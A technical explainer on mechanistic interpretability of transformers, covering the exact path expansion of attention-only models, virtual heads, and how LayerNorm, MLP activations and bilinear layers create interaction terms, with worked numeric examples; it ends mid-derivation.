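# Where nonlinearities break the exact path expansion of transformers

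## How a transformer's parts write to a shared vector, and what "additive" means

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text and outputs a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes these scores through many layers of matrix multiplication and a few other kinds of operations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the separate parts of this computation do.

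Path expansion decomposes a transformer's computation into a sum with one term for each route from input to output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) derived such a sum for small transformers, leaving out several of the usual operations or holding them constant. When those operations are restored, the model has effects that belong to no single route. Whether it can still be decomposed into intelligible pieces depends on how large these effects are and on what counts as a decomposition.

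### One token's way through the model

A good guess at the word that follows "keep it in" is "mind". The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in the models of Elhage and colleagues). Each token has a learned list of numbers, called its embedding. The model first looks up the embedding of each token in the text, which gives one vector per position, or three here. Every later layer adds its output to these vectors, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

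The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. To get a query at "in", each head multiplies the vector there by a learned matrix, W_Q. It multiplies the vectors at "keep", "it" and "in" by a second matrix, W_K, to get a key for each. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by a fixed constant. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "keep", "it" and "in" become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights make up the attention pattern, which covers only the current position and earlier ones because the model has to predict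 what comes next.

The pattern fixes how much the head draws from each position. What it draws depends on two further matrices. W_V turns the vector at each position into a value, the head takes the weighted average of the values, and W_O turns that average into a vector of the residual stream's size. For position i, with A_ij as the weight on position j and x_j as the vector there, the head's output is

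h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

If training has produced suitable matrices, the content that arrives from "keep" makes "mind" more likely to follow "in". Elhage and colleagues call W_O W_V the OV circuit and W_Qᵀ W_K the QK circuit.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer multiplies the vector at one position by an input matrix, which gives a vector that is typically four times as long. It applies a fixed activation function to each number in this longer vector, then multiplies the result by an output matrix. The simplest activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and GeLU is a smoothed version of it. Each number the function outputs is the activation of one neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the layer's output as a sum over neurons, where each neuron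 contributes its activation times its own output vector.

After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the vector at "in" into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities.

One operation is still missing. Modern transformers normalize the vector before each attention layer, each MLP layer and the unembedding, mainly because this keeps training stable. The usual version is LayerNorm:

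LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the vector's entries, σ is their standard deviation (called the LayerNorm scale), γ and β are learned, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β are fixed operations that can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. Dividing by σ is not fixed, because σ depends on the vector itself. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that no linear transformation can therefore replace LayerNorm at inference. Some newer models, including Llama 2, use RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean but keeps the division.

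### Writing adds, reading may not

Interpretability researchers say that a layer "reads from" the residual stream and "writes to" it. Writing is plain vector addition. The final vector at a position is therefore

x_final = x_0 + (outputs of all attention heads) + (outputs of all MLP layers)

where x_0 is the embedding. This holds exactly, for every input. It holds for single heads as well as whole attention layers, although the original description of the transformer hides the fact: that description stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes a sum with one term per head. One can also recover any layer's contribution by subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it, which is how *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures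 the layers of Llama 3.1 70B. And because the unembedding is a matrix, each logit splits the same way, provided one sets the final normalization aside.

A logit's decomposition into a sum is exact for a single run, but we can use the sum to predict other runs only if its terms don't depend on one another. Suppose the logit for "mind" is 3.5, with 0.5 from the embedding, 2 from an attention head and 1 from an MLP layer in a later block. If we delete the head, the logit may not fall to 1.5, because the MLP layer's input included the head's output. Without the head, the MLP layer might contribute 0.2 or 3 instead of 1.

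One component's output can depend on another's only through what it reads from the residual stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes as the only channel between components in different layers and positions of a standard transformer. If a layer's whole computation were a matrix multiplication, the contributions in the stream would pass through without affecting one another, since W(u + v) = Wu + Wv. Normalization breaks this rule. Doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation, so LayerNorm gives the same output for v + v as for v (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), whereas additivity would require twice that output. Activation functions and softmax also break the rule, as does the dot product of query and key, because both factors come from the stream.

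Some newer transformers no longer combine block outputs by a plain sum. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes both the standard design, which adds every update with a fixed coefficient of one, and a newer design called attention residuals, in which each block takes in a softmax-weighted mixture of the embedding and the stored earlier outputs. In the newer design, changing one stored output shifts the weights on all the others. Hyper-connections instead carry several parallel streams per token, with learned mixing between them. DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash use four streams, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures. In the dynamic version that *GHC* (2026) describes, nonlinear functions compute the mixing weights from the current state of the streams. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, on which interpretability researchers have done much of their work, keep the single stream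 and the plain sum.

### Additive functions and the interaction term

A function f is additive if f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. Multiplication by a matrix is the standard example.

In work on real models the starting point is seldom zero. The stream already holds some vector x, and the question is whether one change to it has the same effect when a second change is present. The change a on its own has the effect f(x + a) − f(x), and b on its own has the effect f(x + b) − f(x). Both together have the effect f(x + a + b) − f(x). Take the two separate effects away from the joint one and what remains is the interaction term:

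I = f(x + a + b) − f(x + a) − f(x + b) + f(x)

For f(u) = 2u, every term in f(x + a + b) − f(x + a) − f(x + b) + f(x) cancels, leaving zero. For f(u) = u², everything cancels except 2ab. With x = 1, a = 2 and b = 3, this gives 36 − 9 − 16 + 1 = 12. The 12 comes from a and b jointly, so any rule for dividing it between them is a convention.

Adding a constant to a function does not change its interaction term. The function 2u + 3 is not additive under the strict definition, but its interaction is zero because the constant is added twice and subtracted twice. Bias terms in a transformer are constants of this sort, so adding them creates no interaction.

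A function can be nonlinear in each of two inputs without creating an interaction between them. For example, f(u, v) = u² + v² is nonlinear in both u and v, but changes to u and v don't interact because each variable is squared separately. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for transformers. It defines the interaction between a component and the rest of the model with the same four-term formula, using four runs of the model. The interaction is zero when the downstream computation is additively separable, meaning that it is a function of one change plus a function of the other. So a neuron's activation function, however nonlinear, produces no interaction between two heads if only one of them feeds that neuron and nothing later brings the two effects together.

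Products are the simplest case in which two changes interact. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, build x² as a tiny network that copies x along two branches and multiplies the copies. They add δ1 to x before the copying and δ2 to one copy after it. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by δ1δ2. This is half of what the formula gives for the square above, because δ2 reaches only one of the two factors. So the size of an interaction depends on where in the network the changes are made, as well as on the function being computed.

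### Freezing

Freezing a quantity means running the model once on a prompt, recording the quantity's value, and then treating that value as a constant. Elhage and colleagues introduce freezing for attention patterns as a thought experiment with two runs. They record the patterns in the first run and use them in the second, regardless of what the queries and keys would now produce. In their simplified models, the logits in the second run are then a linear function of the tokens.

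The other nonlinear quantities can be held constant in the same way. For LayerNorm, we record σ and divide by the recorded value, which Baroni and colleagues describe as a routine approximation in the field. For an activation function g, Ernst and colleagues write g(a) as a · (g(a)/a) and hold the ratio g(a)/a constant. With ReLU, the ratio is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, so a frozen neuron either always passes its input through or always outputs 0. Ernst and colleagues hold the ratio constant only when computing gradients and leave the model's forward computation unchanged.

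Freezing part of a function can make it respond incorrectly to changes in its input. If we write u² as u · u and freeze the first factor at its value for u = 5, we get 5u, a linear function with no interaction term. This gives the correct output of 25 at u = 5, but 30 instead of 36 at u = 6. Even very small changes from u = 5 produce an error, because the true function has slope 10 there and the frozen one has slope 5. Freezing has removed one of the two ways u affects the output. Similarly, a frozen model reproduces the output on the prompt that supplied the frozen values, but may respond incorrectly to even a tiny change.

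### Three senses of "decomposable"

Researchers may mean different things when they say that a transformer can or cannot be decomposed. Three of these meanings matter for what follows.

A model is additively decomposable if its output is a sum of terms that do not depend on each other, so that removing or changing one term leaves the others unchanged. Elhage and colleagues claim this for the path terms of their one-layer model, each of which "can be reasoned about independently". The function u² does not decompose this way when u = a + b, because its expansion a² + 2ab + b² includes a term that depends on both a and b.

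In the locally linear sense, the output is such a sum on one particular input, with some quantities frozen. The square u² qualifies, because freezing one factor at u = 5 gives 5u. The main example among language models is *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which builds a copy of the model for a single prompt. The copy replaces the MLP layers with more interpretable networks, adds corrections for the replacements' errors, and freezes the attention patterns and normalization scales. It matches the original's output exactly on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. The comparison is loose because freezing can also give the wrong slope, even at that point.

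The structural sense instead requires parts with identifiable roles and interactions that one can specify, whether or not the effects add. The network of Ernst and colleagues for x² meets this standard, since it consists of a copying step and a multiplier, and δ1δ2 is the interaction. A messier case is a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Some of these heads, the name movers, copy the name to the output, and backup heads contribute more when the name movers are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports how disabling these heads changes the model's margin in favour of the right name, which is normally 2.57. Disabling eleven of them one at a time lowers the margin by amounts that sum to 0.67, while disabling all eleven together lowers it by 1.30. For a random set of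 the same size, the joint effect is about equal to the sum of the individual effects.

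## The exact case: attention-only models with attention patterns held fixed

The output of an attention-only transformer without LayerNorm is exactly a sum over paths when its attention patterns are held fixed. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved this in *Attention is not all you need* (2021), while studying why stacks of pure attention layers make the vectors at all positions alike. Later that year, Elhage and colleagues, who credit that proof, derived the same structure to interpret the weights of trained models.

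### One head, then one layer

In a head's output at position i, Σ_j A_ij · W_OV x_j (with W_OV short for the OV circuit W_O W_V), the pattern A mixes positions without touching the entries inside a vector, whereas W_OV works inside each vector without mixing positions. One can therefore write the head as a pair of matrices acting on x, the table that holds one vector per position:

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) · x

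The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product. Applying A ⊗ W to the vectors x_j gives Σ_j A_ij W x_j at each position i. If A is the identity matrix Id, nothing moves between positions, so Id ⊗ W multiplies every vector by W.

Now suppose that one such operation follows another. Let superscripts number the layers (they are not powers), and let W¹ and W² be the OV matrices of a head in layer 1 and a head in layer 2. After A¹ ⊗ W¹, position j holds Σ_k A¹_jk W¹ x_k. Applying A² ⊗ W² to that gives, at position i,

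Σ_j A²_ij W² (Σ_k A¹_jk W¹ x_k) = Σ_k (Σ_j A²_ij A¹_jk) W²W¹ x_k

The bracket on the right is an entry of the matrix product A²A¹, so the rule is

(A² ⊗ W²)(A¹ ⊗ W¹) = A²A¹ ⊗ W²W¹

Moving W² inside the inner sum is legitimate only because W²(u + v) = W²u + W²v. The whole expansion rests on that step.

A model with no layers at all embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are W_U W_E applied to the current token. It can learn only which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding one attention layer puts a middle factor into the product:

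T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

The Id in the middle factor is the residual stream, which carries the embedding past the heads unchanged. Multiplying out gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E

Expanding the product, which has one factor per stage of the model, gives a sum with one term per path through it: the direct path from embedding to unembedding, and one path through each head. With a single layer of 12 heads, the sum has 13 terms.

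Each matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry gives the amount by which attending to one token raises the logit of another. With 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, but each can be interpreted this way. The term multiplies each entry by the head's attention weight, which depends on the attended token and the current one but not on the predicted one. So a head that makes "mind" likelier after "keep … in" and "bay" likelier after "keep … at" must also mistakenly make "bay" likelier after "keep … in". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their trained models.

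Much of what the head terms contain is copying. A head copies when attending to a token raises that token's logit. These effects lie on the table's diagonal, whose sum equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn), so mostly positive eigenvalues are a sign of copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy. The measure is imperfect because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), a series of informal research notes from the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah explains why the measure works in small models. The embeddings act roughly as features for "this token is X" and the unembeddings as features for "say X", so a copying head's table pairs each token with itself.

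The individual terms of an exact sum may not make sense on their own. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes a one-layer model with an MLP layer, which adds a third kind of path. Its developers trained it without normalization so that each path is a fixed product of matrices. After "ACETYLCHOLIN" the model should predict "E". The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION", but all three also score "E" fairly high, so "E" has the highest total. Some large entries don't help prediction. The largest direct-path entry for the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The researchers attribute such entries to compression, since 4,096 tokens share a residual stream of 256 dimensions.

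They then replaced the MLP with a transcoder (a sparse network trained to imitate it) plus an error term, and wrote out every connection. The expansion makes each number easier to interpret, but it turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million entries. Deleting the 70% of entries with the least effect on the output probabilities raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Even so, the entries that improve the predictions appear to outnumber the original parameters.

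### Two layers and virtual heads

A second attention layer contributes another factor of the same form. If h₁ runs over the heads of layer 1 and h₂ over those of layer 2, the model is

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h₂ A^h₂ ⊗ W_OV^h₂) · (Id + Σ_h₁ A^h₁ ⊗ W_OV^h₁) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

and multiplying out, with the rule above for the products of heads, gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E
 + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E (h over the heads of both layers)
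 + Σ_h₂,h₁ A^h₂A^h₁ ⊗ W_U W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ W_E

The last line is new. Each of its terms has the form A²A¹ ⊗ W²W¹ between embedding and unembedding, the same form as a single head with attention pattern A²A¹ and OV matrix W²W¹. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. The product A²A¹ is also an attention pattern, because multiplying two matrices with nonnegative entries and rows that sum to one gives another such matrix.

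Suppose both heads attend to the previous token in the text "keep it in". The layer-1 head moves information from "keep" to "it", and the layer-2 head then moves it from "it" to "in". The virtual head therefore moves information two tokens, although neither head attends that far. Heads that attend to the previous token are common in trained models, but Elhage and colleagues did not find heads that attend two tokens back. They suggest that virtual heads may already do what such a head would do.

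The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single position and a residual stream that holds one number. Let the embedding put 2 into the stream. There is one head per layer, the layer-1 head multiplying what it reads by 0.5 and the layer-2 head multiplying what it reads by 3. After layer 1 the stream holds 2 + 1 = 3, and after layer 2 it holds 3 + 9 = 12. The expansion of 2 × (1 + 0.5) × (1 + 3) has four terms:

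| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Direct | 2 |
| Layer-1 head only | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Layer-2 head only | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Layer-1 head, then layer-2 head | 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 |

The paths sum to exactly 12, and the output is linear in the embedding, but the effects of deleting heads do not add. Deleting the layer-1 head leaves 8, a loss of 4. Deleting the layer-2 head leaves 3, a loss of 9. Deleting both leaves 2, a loss of 10 rather than 13, because each single deletion already removes the path that runs through both heads. The heads therefore have an interaction of 3, even though the model has no nonlinearity. Dong and colleagues describe such a network as an ensemble whose members depend on one another, because each head takes part in many paths.

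### How many paths there are

In each layer a path either goes through one of the H heads or skips the layer, which gives 1 + H choices. Over L layers there are (1 + H)^L paths. Dong and colleagues also count paths by length, the number of heads a path passes through. There are C(L, l) · H^l paths of length l, where C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l layers out of L.

Two layers of 12 heads give 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 virtual heads, 169 in all. Twelve layers of 12 heads, the size of GPT-2 small, give 13^12 paths, about 2.3 × 10^13. Only 144 of these go through a single head and 9,504 through exactly two, while more than three quarters go through 11 or 12 heads. Nobody can inspect that many terms, so an exact expansion of a model this size is useful only if most terms are negligible or if one can handle them in groups.

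### Which assumptions are harmless

The expansion can leave out biases without loss of generality. A bias in the values or outputs of a head adds the same vector at every position. Later heads take weighted averages over positions, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector, so later layers only multiply the bias by fixed matrices. Dong and colleagues show that all such biases in the network combine into one constant vector, the same for every input. Biases in the queries and keys affect only the attention patterns, which are held fixed here.

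Position information does not break the exact expansion either. The models of Elhage and colleagues add it just before W_Q and W_K, so it affects where a head attends but never enters the values. If a model instead adds a position vector to the embedding, the same paths carry that vector as a second input.

Elhage and colleagues class ignoring LayerNorm among their more superficial changes, but their trained models used it. The path expansion is exact for those models only if the LayerNorm scale, σ, is held fixed along with the attention patterns. As the researchers explain, dividing by σ rescales all the paths through a LayerNorm by the same factor, which varies with the input. Even on one prompt, this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. Batch normalization, which uses a fixed mean and variance after training, would have made the algebra match the model exactly.

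Leaving out MLP layers is by far the largest simplification, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads exchange information with them, so we can understand less than the remaining third of the parameters without studying the MLP layers.

### The two-run argument

The remaining assumption is that the attention patterns are constant. In a real model they depend on the tokens, so the equation for T holds for every prompt, but some of its matrices change from prompt to prompt. The two-run argument shows exactly what is linear about the equation.

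We represent the prompt as t, with each token as a one-hot vector. The second run uses the attention patterns recorded in the first, so every term of the expansion is a fixed matrix. These matrices add up to a single linear map M, and the logits are M applied to t.

If "hold" replaces "keep" in the prompt while the recorded attention patterns stay fixed, the logits change by M applied to the difference of the two words' one-hot vectors, regardless of the other tokens. In the unfrozen model, the new word would also change a key, which changes how much later positions attend to that word. The frozen run leaves out this part of the effect.

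The argument shows that the OV circuits account for the whole output once the attention patterns are given, and that it makes sense to study these circuits on their own. It does not explain why the patterns are what they are. The theorem of Dong and colleagues makes the same division, since each path carries an input-dependent product of attention patterns and a fixed product of weight matrices.

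### Three ways for one head to feed another

Each head reads the stream through three matrices, so an earlier head can influence a later one in three ways. In V-composition, the later head's values contain the earlier head's output. The pair then moves information as a single virtual head would, and the expansion gives it its own term. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, and in K-composition it enters the later head's keys. Both change where the later head attends, which no term of the form A²A¹ ⊗ W²W¹ represents. When the patterns are frozen, the recorded A² already includes this change.

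Elhage and colleagues estimated all three kinds of composition from the weights of a two-layer model. For V-composition, they multiplied the two heads' OV matrices and took the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They divided that by the norms of the separate matrices and subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. The only substantial composition in their diagram was K-composition between one layer-1 head and some of the layer-2 heads.

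They later found that the diagram was wrong. To save computing time, their software had reordered the matrices inside the products before taking the norm. The sum of the diagonal is the same for PQ and QP, but the Frobenius norm can differ. For example, if P has a single 1 in its top right corner and Q a single 1 in its top left, then PQ is zero and QP is not. The corrected diagram shows more composition between heads than the original. The main addition is that two of the layer-2 heads also rely on a layer-1 head that attends to the last several tokens. The K-composition in the original diagram remains as important.

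### Measuring what longer paths add

Even if the measured V-composition were small for every pair of heads, virtual heads could still be important, because 144 small terms might matter together. Ordinary ablation can't remove these terms, since no activation in the running model corresponds to everything that went through two heads. Elhage and colleagues solved this by running the model repeatedly, using activations saved from earlier runs.

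Run 1 records the attention patterns, and all later runs reuse them. Run 2 saves each head's output but adds zero to the residual stream in its place, so the logits contain only the direct path. Every head reads only the embedding in this run, so each saved output is the contribution of that head alone. Run 3 adds those saved outputs to the stream and saves the new outputs instead of adding them, so the logits contain the direct path and all paths through one head. Each later run increases the maximum path length by one head.

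In the scalar example, run 2 outputs 2 and saves 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the layer-1 head and 3 × 2 = 6 for the layer-2 head. Run 3 outputs 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. Its input to the layer-2 head is 2 + 1 = 3, so the new saved value for that head is 3 × 3 = 9. Run 4 outputs 2 + 1 + 9 = 12, the full result. The increments 2, 7 and 3 are the totals for paths through no heads, one head and two heads. For a 12-layer model, 14 runs would sort all 2.3 × 10^13 paths into 13 groups by length.

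Elhage and colleagues recorded the loss at each stage and took the differences. In their two-layer model the virtual heads had a "pretty small marginal effect", and among the single-head terms those of layer 2 deserved the most attention. This check measures loss directly and does not depend on the faulty diagram. But the loss is not linear in the logits, so the effect measured for virtual heads is what they add once the shorter paths are present, and it might be larger if the paths were added in another order. The published steps freeze only the attention patterns. If LayerNorm ran as usual, removing paths changed its scales too, and the differences in loss include the effect of that change.

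More importantly, the result does not measure Q- and K-composition. The patterns come from run 1, where the layer-1 heads had already influenced the queries and keys of layer 2. When run 3 includes "single-head" paths, each layer-2 head still attends where the layer-1 heads led it to attend. A layer-2 head that would attend to the wrong places without a layer-1 head therefore still counts entirely as a single-head term. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, are heads of this kind, and they are the main use of composition that Elhage and colleagues found in the model.

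Dong and colleagues tested path length differently, using six-layer models with two or three heads per layer. They trained these on three small tasks: memorizing random labels, sorting letters and picking out the points on a convex hull. They drew random sets of paths of the same length, summed their outputs and made predictions from that sum alone. Predictions from paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. The direct path carried no useful information. Longer paths did little better than guessing, partly because attention averages over positions, so a long chain of heads tends to leave every position with the same vector.

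This test can understate the importance of long paths, since a term that predicts badly alone may still improve the predictions of shorter paths. The method of repeated runs would capture that improvement. Both experiments found that short paths contribute most to the models' predictions, but both used small models, and Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter much more in larger ones.

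### The same expansion with a nonlinear layer

It is tempting to expand a full transformer in the same way. *The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did so for a block with an attention layer and an MLP. The block is (MLP + Id) ∘ (Att + Id), where ∘ means that the right-hand operation comes first, and the post multiplied it out into

MLP∘Att + MLP + Att + Id

A commenter objected that the four-term sum x + Att(x) + MLP(x) + MLP(Att(x)) treats MLP(u + v) as if it were MLP(u) + MLP(v). The block computes x + Att(x) + MLP(x + Att(x)), and the last term does not split. For example, let the MLP be a single ReLU, with x = 2 and Att(x) = −3. The true output is 2 − 3 + ReLU(−1) = −1, but the four-term sum gives 2 − 3 + ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) = 1. The author accepted the objection and asked whether it also applies to an attention layer that reads an MLP's output. It does, unless the attention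 pattern is held fixed, because the layer is then linear in its input and the expansion holds.

Another participant replied that departures from linearity might be small in practice. As a hint of this, they noted that people can often merge two trained models by interpolating their weights. The departures may be small for some layers and prompts, but the equation would still not be exact.

The commenter pointed to two descriptions that still hold when the model has nonlinearities. The factorized view is the sum of the input and every component's actual output, where later outputs may depend on earlier ones. The treeified view gives every path from input to output its own copies of the components along it, so an experimenter can feed altered input to one path and leave the others alone. But where paths meet at an MLP, the MLP still receives their sum, so the output is not a sum of separate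 path contributions. The post's author wondered what use the treeified view was in that case, and the commenter answered that it lets researchers test which paths matter for a particular behaviour.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, apply the factorized view to a two-layer transformer with MLPs, trained to predict sequences from Markov chains (random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one). The input to any block is a sum of earlier outputs, and they treat each summand as an edge in a graph, with separate edges into the queries, keys and values. They replace the vector on one edge at a time with its average over a batch of inputs and measure how much the model's predictions change. They do not need to assume that effects add along paths. They use this method to extract four sparse circuits, one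 for each strategy the model adopts under different training conditions. With minor alterations, a model restricted to one of these circuits keeps much of its performance.

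## Cross terms from MLP activations and LayerNorm: the algebra

The activation function is the only part of an MLP layer that blocks the path expansion. The matrices on either side of it are linear, so we can still write out every path into and out of a neuron exactly.

### Paths into a neuron

Elhage and colleagues do this for a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer, leaving out LayerNorm and biases. A neuron's pre-activation is the number it receives before its activation function acts. If W_I is the MLP's input matrix, the pre-activations are

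a_pre = (Id ⊗ W_I W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_I W_OV^h W_E) · t

This is the equation for the logits of a one-layer attention-only model, with W_I in place of W_U. Each row of W_I W_E belongs to one neuron and lists how strongly each possible current token excites or inhibits it. W_I W_OV^h W_E does the same for the tokens that head h attends to. With 12 heads, 13 paths lead into each neuron, and if we fix the attention patterns, their contributions add exactly. After the neuron, the MLP's output matrix followed by W_U gives each activation's effect on each logit, which is also linear.

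Between the two sides, the activation function turns the 13 contributions into one number, and we can no longer multiply through. Elhage and colleagues conclude that we have to work out what individual neurons represent, as earlier researchers had done for vision models, but they found this much harder in language models. Depth adds to the difficulty because a later neuron also reads the outputs of earlier neurons, so a route from a token to a logit may cross several activation functions.

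If a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1 and two heads each contribute 0.8 to its pre-activation, it outputs ReLU(−1) = 0 with neither head, ReLU(−0.2) = 0 with either head alone, and ReLU(0.6) = 0.6 with both. The interaction term is 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.6, which is the neuron's entire output, because neither head changes the output on its own.

The pre-activation is positive, so we freeze the gate at 1. The output then splits into 0.8 from each head and −1 from the bias, which add up to 0.6. But if we remove one head, the frozen gate gives 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, while the true output is 0. Freezing the gate can also give the wrong output when we add a head. On a prompt where only one of the heads contributes, the recorded gate is 0, so the frozen gate still gives 0 after we add the second head, while the true output rises to 0.6.

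A ReLU's interaction is zero if the pre-activations in all four runs of the interaction formula fall on the same side of its threshold. With a bias of 0 instead of −1, for instance, the interaction is 1.6 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = 0. The interaction is never larger in magnitude than the smaller of the two contributions. When it is nonzero, it is positive if the contributions have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. GeLU has a smooth bend instead of a threshold, and for small contributions a and b its interaction is approximately g″ · a · b, where g″ is the curvature of the activation function at the current pre-activation. Far from the bend, the curvature is almost zero.

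Interactions can also involve more than two contributions. If a neuron has a bias of −2 and three heads contribute 0.8 each, any two of them give ReLU(−0.4) = 0, but all three give ReLU(0.4) = 0.4. Every single effect and pairwise interaction is zero, so the whole output is a three-way interaction. We can always recover an exact sum by giving each subset of the contributions its own term, but a neuron with 13 incoming paths has 2^13 = 8,192 subsets. The terms also have to be recomputed for each prompt, because they depend on which combinations of contributions put the neuron above its threshold.

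### Activations that are polynomials

Suppose that the neuron squares its pre-activation. Its output is (0.8 + 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, which expands into

0.64 + 0.64 + 1 + 1.28 − 1.6 − 1.6

The first three terms are the squares of the two heads' contributions and of the bias. The 1.28 is the cross term between the heads, and each −1.6 is a cross term between a head and the bias. To remove a head, we delete every term that contains it, which leaves 0.64 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.04. This matches the true output, (−0.2)² = 0.04. Unlike the frozen gate, the expansion stays correct after the removal, because each term explicitly includes every contribution it depends on. There are no three-way terms. With 13 incoming paths and no bias, the square has 13 squares and 78 cross terms, 91 in all.

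Real language models can come close to this case. Many current models use gated MLPs, which compute (Wx) ⊙ s(Vx), the entrywise product of two projections of the input, with an activation function s applied to one of them. SwiGLU is the common version. Without s, the layer is bilinear. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows how to analyse bilinear layers from their weights alone.

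One entry of the product is (w·x)(v·x), which is a sum of w_i v_j x_i x_j over all pairs of input entries. The coefficients w_i v_j form a matrix, and the matrices for all the output entries together form a third-order tensor (a table with three indices). For any direction u in the layer's output, the tensor gives one symmetric matrix Q, and the output along u is xᵀQx. If the stream is the sum of two contributions p and q, this is

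pᵀQp + qᵀQq + 2pᵀQq

The last term is the interaction between them. For a quadratic form, the four-term formula gives 2aᵀQb for changes a and b, because the starting point x cancels. The interaction between two given changes is therefore the same on every prompt and can be computed from the weights, whereas for a ReLU it depends on what else is in the stream. Adding biases, as in (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c), adds only linear and constant terms, which create no interactions.

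Pearce and colleagues then split Q into its eigenvectors v_i, which turns the output along u into Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)². This sum has no cross terms between eigenvectors, but heads are still not additive, because a head's output usually has parts along many eigenvectors, and the eigenvectors change with u.

Pearce and colleagues give an example of a layer using a cross term in a six-layer language model with bilinear MLPs, which they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations as sums of a few learned directions called features. One output feature becomes active on negations such as "not" and favours positive words such as "good". It needs two inputs together, a negation feature and a feature that favours negative words, and each has a negligible effect alone. The matrix Q for this output has one large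 positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. A product of two inputs should give this pattern, since pq = ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)², where the two squares cancel when q is zero. Those two eigenvectors alone give an estimate that correlates at 0.66 with the feature's true activation, and at 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues say that they picked this circuit by hand, so it doesn't show what is typical. They also found that two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most features in the three models they examined. The features came from autoencoders trained on data, so only the connections between them come purely from the weights.

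The bilinear version performs only slightly worse. In six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on the same amount of text, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU version 1.321. SwiGLU needed 6% less training to reach 1.337. With equal training time, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.336 for SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually making its activation function linear during fine-tuning. Its loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy fine-tuned without the change.

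### What stacking does

An exact expansion of one layer does not stay small when another layer follows. Let a layer take a number x to x + x², with the first term for the residual stream. A second layer of the same kind gives

(x + x²) + (x + x²)² = x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴

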